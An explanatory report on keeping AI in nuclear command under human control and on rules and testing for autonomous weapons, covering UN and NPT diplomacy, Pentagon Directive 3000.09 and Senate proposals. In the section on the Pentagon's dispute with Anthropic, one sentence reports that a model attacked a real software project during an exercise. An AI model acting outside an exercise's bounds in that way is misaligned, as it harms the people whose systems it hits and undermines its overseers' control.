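The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) was its first resolution on AI in nuclear command. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies under which these systems would not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to explain voluntarily how they would put this into practice. The Assembly adopted the non-binding resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions.

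No nuclear weapon state voted in favour, according to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from RSIS, a research school in Singapore. Elbahtimy's *10 Issues to Watch in the 2026 Review Conference* lists France, Russia, Britain and the United States as opponents, so China presumably abstained.

Four governments therefore voted against a demand for something that they had already promised in some form. Their votes do not show that they want machines to decide, because the resolution contains other things they could object to. It covers the whole command system, including warning, which is more than some of them had promised. Each of its main demands also refers to "the total elimination of nuclear weapons", a phrase that nuclear powers tend to resist. The United States had a broader objection. Its delegation said that the companion resolution on military AI risked taking the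 "unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime", and the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the American vote on nuclear command to the same outlook.

The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had another chance to agree in the spring of 2026. Under the treaty, in force since 1970, five nuclear powers commit to pursuing disarmament and the other members commit not to acquire nuclear weapons. On 6 May, the president of the treaty's review conference, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated a draft that called for effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times. Many states supported this, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026), and several wanted an explicit requirement for human control over decisions about using nuclear weapons.

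The text became weaker instead. Elbahtimy (2026) explains in *One Day To Go* that a later draft still called for human control, but the 21 May version replaced this with a reference to "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies". InDepthNews reports that only Russia had opposed the language on AI in nuclear command. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) write in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that all five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments, but they mean commitments to reduce the number and importance of nuclear weapons. Russia was therefore probably the main objector on human control, though the other four had declined to support a similar demand only months earlier.

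The conference ended on 22 May with no agreed document, the third in a row to do so. The main cause was a dispute between the United States and Iran over a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) confirms that the final draft no longer mentioned human control, so adopting it would not have committed states to anything on that issue.

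On 4 December 2026, the 75 members of a treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright called on all nine nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. None of them attended the meeting, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report published by 95.5 WSB.

### What the leader sees

Lin, a Stanford researcher on technology and security, calls the national promises useful but thinks they do not go far enough. He imagines a chain of command in which AI does everything from processing satellite and radar data to giving the national leader a confident recommendation. The leader makes the final decision, so there is a human in the loop, but his only information comes from the AI.

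The detector in the earlier example was 99.9% accurate, yet only 9% of its peacetime reports of an attack were right. A president who had heard only the accuracy figure might treat a report as near certain and order retaliation. He could then start a nuclear war by mistake, even though his government had kept its promise that a human would decide.

Lin adds that an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the simulated attack of November 1979 for a real one, because a realistic exercise supplies all the data that a real attack would. His conclusion depends on whether the AI gets its data directly from the sensors or from a computer like NORAD's. A government could choose either design without breaking any of the promises above, except perhaps the 2022 joint statement.

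Even that statement is unclear about warning. Su and colleagues identify three areas in which states use or might use AI: strategic warning, targeting, and decision support. They write that states have yet to define which actions in these areas a person must oversee. For example, planning software could choose which attack options to put before the president. If it left out the option of waiting, a president with ten minutes to decide might not think to ask for it.

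Promises about who decides on nuclear use would not prevent some dangers that arise outside nuclear command. Lin gives the example of an AI authorised to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also served the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy might mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear one. AI could also help a navy find missile submarines, which would make a first strike more tempting.

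### Judging each use separately

Lin thinks that handing the launch decision to AI is absurd and that no serious proposal to do so has emerged, which rather overlooks Lowther and McGiffin. At the other extreme, he says, nobody minds if an officer's word processor completes a sentence. Most proposed uses fall in between, and he suggests judging each of them separately. AI is less risky, in his view, when more of these conditions hold:

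- A mistake would do little harm.
- Businesses already use AI for something similar, so there is experience to draw on.
- People have enough time to review the output.
- Someone can check the output against a known right answer.
- The rest of the system can work without the AI.
- People could prevent the worst results of a failure.

Software that predicts when a missile part will wear out meets nearly all of these conditions. An inspector can examine the part, airlines have similar programs, and a wrong prediction usually wastes only a spare. Software that judges whether a nuclear attack is under way does badly on the first four. It could be separable if officers kept their own access to the sensors. On the last condition, Lin notes that a launch system would be less dangerous if someone could disable a missile fired by accident, but nobody can do that with today's intercontinental missiles.

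A government could turn these conditions into a formal risk assessment that the military must complete before it adds AI to any part of nuclear command. It could also directly limit AI's role in warning, for example by requiring an officer to compare any AI assessment with sensor data that the AI has not processed before the assessment reaches the president. The officers' check in November 1979 was quick enough to suggest that this rule would work for most attacks, though not for a missile fired from close to the coast.

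Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, proposes that the nuclear states go further together by making a formal commitment to human control, preferably binding, and holding technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI from taking actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. Military officials would report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations, and independent auditors would check their safeguards. Nobel laureates, AI researchers and nuclear experts who met at the Vatican in July 2026 also called on governments to act, in a statement that the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) calls the Rome Declaration.

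Changing the weapons might reduce the danger of a false warning more than any rule about software would. Lin points out that a country without missiles in silos would not need to launch on warning, so a false report would be less dangerous whether it came from AI or a person. He takes no position on whether the United States should give up its silos. Kimball favours moving away from plans for prompt retaliation.

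### Why inspectors could not check

Arms control treaties have mostly limited things that the other side could see. Satellites can photograph a missile silo or a submarine under construction, and inspectors can count warheads. But Lin writes that nobody can tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code running on it, and that a determined government could easily disguise the code's purpose. Even the full program might not reveal how a learned system would behave.

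Even if inspectors examined a country's command system and found that it only gave advice, its owners could install a different program the next day. The inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved program, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the program, and compare it on their next visit. But they could check only the computers they were shown, on the days they were there. In a system like Lowther and McGiffin's, the owners would not have to change the program, because the president could switch the approved version from manual to automatic in a crisis.

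Governments also have a good reason to refuse such inspections. A rival that learned how a warning system recognises an attack could look for an attack the system would miss. Inspectors who saw enough to be sure that a person was in control might therefore learn how to help their own country strike first.

The decline of arms control makes this even harder. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Rakotoarimanga (2026), in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*, notes that this left the two countries with no binding arrangement for transparency about their arsenals. Governments that no longer inspect each other's missiles are unlikely to agree to software inspections.

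### What an unverified promise is worth

Lin concludes that states are very unlikely to reach acceptable agreements limiting AI in nuclear command and should not count on them. A government that kept such an agreement would give up useful technology without knowing whether its rival had done the same. He puts more hope in each state restraining itself.

This argument is strongest where a country would gain by cheating. A navy that secretly used AI to find enemy submarines would gain an advantage over a rival that kept its promise not to, so such a promise would mean little without inspection. A promise not to build a machine that launches nuclear weapons automatically is different, because keeping it also protects a country from starting a war by mistake. Breaking it secretly would also bring little benefit, since the main argument for automatic retaliation is that it deters an enemy who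 knows about it, and a government would have to announce that it had broken its promise to get that effect.

The Soviet Union was an exception in keeping Perimeter secret, possibly because the system was meant to reassure its own leaders. A government with the same motive today could promise human control and still build a system that launches without it. But few governments are likely to want a secret system, so promises of human control over the final decision are probably more reliable than the lack of inspection suggests.

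Promises about warning are weaker. AI that assesses an attack faster gives a government more minutes to decide, even if no one else knows about it, and each government may fear that its rivals already have this advantage. Governments are therefore most tempted to rely more on software, and to check it less, in warning, which most of the promises leave out.

The promises can still have some effect at home. An officer told to remove a human check can point to the stated policy, and members of Congress can ask the Pentagon how a new system complies with section 1638. A country could also begin the audits that Kimball proposes by having its own security-cleared auditors examine its command software repeatedly, without revealing it to an enemy. Their reports would not satisfy a suspicious rival, but they could show the country's own leaders whether an officer still checks the warning before it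 reaches them.

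## What rules apply to other autonomous weapons?

The nuclear promises do not cover the weapons that armed forces are automating fastest, such as drones and short-range missiles. No treaty deals specifically with autonomy in these weapons, although the ordinary law of armed conflict applies to them. The most detailed public rules are in Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023.

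The directive allows a weapon to select and attack targets without anyone approving each attack, provided that senior officials have agreed to the weapon beforehand. Officials often describe the directive as requiring a human in the loop, and a Pentagon statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* maintains that under it "a human operator has always been in the loop". War on the Rocks points out that the directive has no such requirement, and its text confirms this.

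### Two rounds of approval

AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets out the approval procedure, which has two rounds. Before formal development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior American officer, must approve the weapon. They check the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before any unit receives the weapon, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. They check that the tests took place under realistic conditions, that crews can understand the controls, and that the legal review is complete.

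A weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings, or the enemy's likely countermeasures, change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. The deputy defence secretary can waive both rounds of approval if there is an urgent military need, but not the separate requirement to test.

Outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviews are. In 2019, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed one. In 2023, the Pentagon told DefenseScoop that it could not comment on the process for any particular weapon. Congress has since included a section on notification of waivers in the 2026 defence act, listed in AGORA as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

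### Weapons that skip the review

Many automatic weapons already in service don't need senior approval. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that fire at objects to defend a staffed base or a crewed ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks. It also exempts supervised weapons that protect drones and other uncrewed vehicles on operations. Phalanx and Aegis probably qualify when they defend their own ships.

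Golden Dome may not qualify for the exemption, which is for "local defense". The exemption allows the weapon to be some distance from the base it protects, but a shield for the whole United States is hardly local. If the Pentagon interprets the term that way, interceptors in orbit would need both rounds of approval before they could fire automatically.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt too, and it is not always clear which weapons those are. An operator may select a "specific target group" for such a weapon, meaning a particular formation of tanks but not tanks in general. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a formation seen 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, so the drones have to look for them one by one. If the operator's original choice still covers whatever they find, the drones can do much of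 the target selection themselves without having gone through a senior review.

A nuclear launch machine might also count as semi-autonomous and skip this review, although nuclear weapons have other rules of their own.

### What the tests have to show

The duty to test covers exempt weapons as well. The directive is fairly specific about what testers must look at:

- whether the weapon works as expected in realistic surroundings, against an enemy who adapts to it;
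- whether it finishes an attack within the time and area that the commander intended, and otherwise stops or asks for instructions;
- whether it does anything that nobody anticipated;
- whether engineers can reprogram it quickly after a mistake;
- whether changes to the software have weakened any critical safety feature.

For the last of these, the directive calls for automated tools such as simulation "whenever feasible". Requiring tests against an adapting enemy answers, at least on paper, the objection that a real opponent will not attack in the ways the testers chose.

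The directive sets no pass mark. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will avoid unintended attacks, and must reduce the risk of such attacks to "acceptable levels". The directive adds that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, since a weapon could achieve that by never firing. That is reasonable, but until there is a figure, the approving officials have to decide what is acceptable for each weapon. The under secretary for research is responsible for overseeing work on minimum standards of risk and reliability.

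The error rate that officials accept greatly affects how much testing is needed. Suppose a drone hunts tanks, and officials will accept it attacking one in every 1,000 civilian vehicles it encounters. By the rule of three, 3,000 encounters without a mistake would show with 95% confidence that the drone meets this limit, and testers could run many of those on a range. If officials will accept only one in 100,000, testers need 300,000 encounters without a mistake, and nearly all of them would have to be simulated.

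The acceptable level should also depend on how many drones the army intends to use. If it sends out 10,000 and each passes five civilian vehicles, it should expect about 50 wrong attacks at the first limit. At the second limit, it should expect about one wrong attack in every two such operations. An official who considers one drone at a time could easily approve a rate that is intolerable for the whole fleet.

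### How much human judgment is appropriate

The directive's main requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the omission was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon's surroundings.

A gun that defends a ship against missiles at sea needs less human supervision than a drone looking for fighters in a town. Testers therefore cannot fail a weapon for lacking appropriate human judgment until somebody has decided how much that weapon needs. They can measure whether an operator understood the screen and stopped a bad attack in time, but the approving officials have to decide whether stopping 80% of bad attacks is enough.

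American allies use similar words. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives Britain's standard as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care". British policy also includes meaningful human control, to be achieved through human involvement that suits the context, which is much the same standard.

### The dispute with Anthropic

On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that Anthropic then rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. In February and March, the Pentagon took coercive action against the company, which Liang calls unprecedented.

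Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that current models were not dependable enough to select and attack targets with no person involved, though he allowed that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence. The Pentagon held that the military, not its suppliers, should choose among lawful uses. It told NOTUS that responsibility lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

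The Pentagon's best argument is that the government should have the final say over how the military uses a company's software, because voters can remove a government but have no say over a company's terms of use. A supplier that could switch off a weapon's software during a war would also endanger the troops relying on it. A missile-defence crew that lost its software during a raid would be as helpless against incoming missiles as the Patriot battery at Dhahran was.

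However, a limit that both sides agreed to before delivery differs from a hidden switch, and the military can buy from someone else if it dislikes the terms. "Any lawful use" also rules out little here, because no treaty bans fully autonomous weapons and the Pentagon's directive allows them after review. The doubt about reliability was reasonable too. In July, one of Anthropic's models attacked a real software project during an exercise. That incident doesn't settle who should decide, but it suggests that a buyer should want to know a supplier's concerns.

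### A new directive by September

On 5 June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered Hegseth to issue an updated version of the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that. As of early December, the 2023 version still appears to be the latest one available to the public.

The memorandum blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed the adoption of AI, and it orders officials to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can disable a system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy.

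The memorandum still calls for AI systems that are reliable and controllable. It gives officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing them and provides for a military and intelligence AI test range if funding is available. The worry is that speed will take priority over testing when the two conflict. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week later to ask how a hurried revision would prevent attacks on friendly troops. He also raised the possibility of an enemy tricking a poorly tested weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, so that the ally would close its bases to American forces.

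Some want the new directive to cover more than the old one. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. The 2023 directive does not apply to autonomous systems that aren't weapons, so software that only recommends targets is probably exempt from its reviews. Under the CSIS proposal, a program like Maven might need approval before commanders could rely on its target lists.

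### What the Senate committee proposed

In the same week in June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. As Liang reports, the draft encourages the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, but it would also write the directive's review process into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer abolish it by issuing a new directive. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the weapon would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets.

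The draft would also prohibit the use of autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This is much firmer than section 1638 of the earlier defence act, which only describes what AI "should" not do. The draft would probably outlaw the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin propose, in which the program itself would authorise the strike. It would not stop software from alerting the president to an attack under way, and it omits a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed.

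Much of the rest comes from a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and some from one by Senator Mark Kelly. Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) has the more detailed test requirements. The Pentagon could not field a weapon that can select and attack targets without human supervision until the independent testing office, DOT&E, had certified it. A red team would first have to try to deceive the weapon under realistic conditions, including jamming and false signals. Any significant change to the weapon's software or surroundings would require new tests, and DOT&E would have to publish its testing standards within 18 months.

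Giving the final check to independent testers is better than leaving it to officials who may be eager to have the weapon. But Kelly's bill doesn't set a pass mark either. It refers to the Pentagon's existing reliability standards, and many of its design rules apply only "when appropriate given system design". DOT&E is also poorly placed to take on the work, because it lost most of its civilian posts in 2025 and, according to Liang, the latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

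The bill's most useful provision for gathering evidence is a central record of incidents, modelled on airline safety reporting. It would include cases in which software selected the wrong target but nobody fired. If the record showed that operators had stopped 1,900 of 2,000 wrong selections, the Pentagon could estimate from real operations that operators catch 95% of mistakes. The true figure would be lower, because some mistakes would go unnoticed and unrecorded, but the estimate would still be better evidence than the experiments with students and cadets.

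The bill would not prohibit autonomous weapons that intercept incoming threats, as long as human supervision "remains part of the operational design". A weapon whose supervisor has two seconds to stop a shot might meet this condition, so the exemption should probably depend on whether the supervisor has enough time to act.

The House committee's milder version told the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when updating the directive but left the details to the department. The House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the bill on 8 December, according to *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026). The Senate committee's rules, including the nuclear prohibition, will become law only if that text contains them and Congress and the president approve it.

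### A command for drones

On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. The target date for it to begin operating is 1 October 2027, according to an internal memorandum of 30 November described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Hegseth's staff plan to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January. Such a command needs legislation, but according to the memorandum, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

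Despite the command's name, remote pilots may control many of its drones. The memorandum describes the command's mission as working with industry to build affordable uncrewed forces quickly and in large numbers, and winning "the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does.

Large numbers of drones make the acceptable error rate more important, as the example of 10,000 drones shows, but they could also help with testing. A headquarters that saw every drone's results could spot a fault that appears once in 50,000 flights, which no single unit would notice. The command would have to collect data on failures as carefully as it counts drones, and its mission statement does not mention testing.

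### Talks that need everyone's agreement

The main international talks on autonomous weapons began more than ten years ago. They take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The treaty covers only conventional weapons, so an agreement there would not apply to nuclear retaliation, but it could apply to interceptors. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

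Most supporters of new rules favour a two-tier approach, which would ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and allow the rest under conditions, such as limits on what they may attack, where and for how long. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot predict well enough. An interceptor that fires only at missiles would fall into the second tier.

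Testing matters to both tiers because test results are the main evidence that a weapon is predictable. But "predictable enough" needs a threshold, as do the Pentagon's "acceptable levels". Without one, each government can test its own weapon, decide the result is good enough, and place the weapon in the tier that allows it.

In the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, most states have backed further work. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to four, and another a year later by 166 votes to three. Russia voted against both. Neither resolution is binding, and neither started negotiations on a treaty.

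The parties to the Geneva convention held a review conference in November 2026. Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the effort to start negotiating a binding agreement. According to Jurist, opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented the negotiations. On 21 November, the parties instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument. The parties will decide whether to make it binding after the experts finish.

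Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate binding rules. The experts can now draft an instrument, but any state can still block it in 2028.

### What the governments want

Supporters of a treaty argue that the existing laws of war, which rely on a person to judge whether a target is lawful, were not designed for automated targeting. They want a clear duty to keep people in control. The title of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* may slightly overstate support, because Jurist describes the 98 states as either supporting a binding agreement or being open to negotiating one.

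The United States prefers voluntary norms to a treaty. It already has detailed rules of its own, which it can adapt as weapons change, and in 2025 it objected to anything resembling a global regime for military AI. Voluntary norms may also attract countries that would refuse a treaty. But a country can abandon voluntary norms or rewrite its own rules whenever they become inconvenient.

Russia argues that existing law already governs autonomous weapons and that any discussion must balance humanitarian concerns against national defence. Deliberately attacking civilians is indeed illegal with any weapon, but a general duty to spare civilians doesn't establish how many mistakes a weapon may make in testing or who must be able to stop it.

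China has said for years that it would support a ban, but only on a very narrow group of weapons. To qualify, a weapon would have to be impossible to stop once launched and able to change its own behaviour beyond what people expected, among other things. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so the ban would barely restrict China. India voted against the 2023 resolution. It considers a binding treaty premature and wants the talks to stay within the Geneva convention, where it has a veto.

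Ukraine's situation shows why a country at war might be wary of strict rules. In June 2025, it attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small drones. According to Just Security, operators selected the final targets, but the drones could adjust their flight and carry out the attack after losing their radio signal. Russia can jam radio links, so a rule requiring an operator to stay in contact until impact would favour whichever side was better at jamming. A rule that let an operator choose the target beforehand would be much easier for Ukraine to accept.

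A group of willing states could negotiate a treaty outside the Geneva talks, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States, Russia, China and India still haven't joined that treaty. A similar one on autonomous weapons would mostly bind countries that have few of them, though it might also make the weapons harder to sell and more embarrassing to use. The Geneva talks work by consensus, and an agreement that every military power accepts may not restrict any of them very much.

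### Reviews that only the owner sees

International law already contains one duty that depends on testing. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires countries that have joined the protocol to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined, but the Pentagon's directive requires legal reviews, including for modified weapons.

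Lawyers cannot judge whether a drone can distinguish soldiers from civilians without knowing how often it failed in tests. If the tests left out people carrying farm tools, the lawyers may approve a weapon that attacks farmers. Systems that learn are harder to judge, because each round of retraining could change how well they distinguish soldiers from civilians. States do not have to publish or share their legal reviews, so another country cannot find out whether the tests were any good.

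Drafts from the Geneva experts have gone somewhat further. Versions from 2025 called for human judgment and control suited to the context, for limits on targets, area and duration, and for testing and legal review before use. They set no pass mark for the tests and did not provide for inspectors.

### Could anyone check?

Human control would be very hard to verify, for the same reason as in nuclear command. A drone such as Anduril's Altius looks the same whether or not its operator has to approve each attack.

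Even examining an attack afterwards may not settle whether a weapon acted autonomously. A 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya that had hunted retreating forces without needing a data link to their operators. Some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous. The manufacturer disputed this, saying that a human operator is meant to carry out such strikes. Records of how the drones selected their targets, like those in the Senate committee's draft, might have resolved the dispute, but only those under suspicion would have them.

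Inspectors could check more about testing. A treaty could require governments to publish their test methods, as Kelly's bill would require of DOT&E, so that foreign experts could judge whether the methods were sound. Governments would refuse to publish full results because these would show an enemy where a weapon fails. They could invite foreign observers to a demonstration, but the observers would see only the version on display, in conditions the host government chose.

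Armies use drones and missiles constantly, so these weapons leave more evidence of how they perform than a nuclear launch machine would. If a weapon that was supposed to make one mistake in 100,000 encounters hit 20 buses in a month, outsiders would have good reason to doubt its tests, even if they didn't know whether a person had approved each attack.

This suggests that the easiest rules to enforce would limit what a weapon does rather than specify who chooses its targets. Suppose a treaty required every autonomous drone to shut down within an hour and stay inside a marked area. If a drone attacked a village 50 kilometres outside that area, the attack would be evidence of a breach, whether a person or the software had chosen the target. Investigators could establish the breach from the wreckage and the time of the attack, without reading the drone's code.
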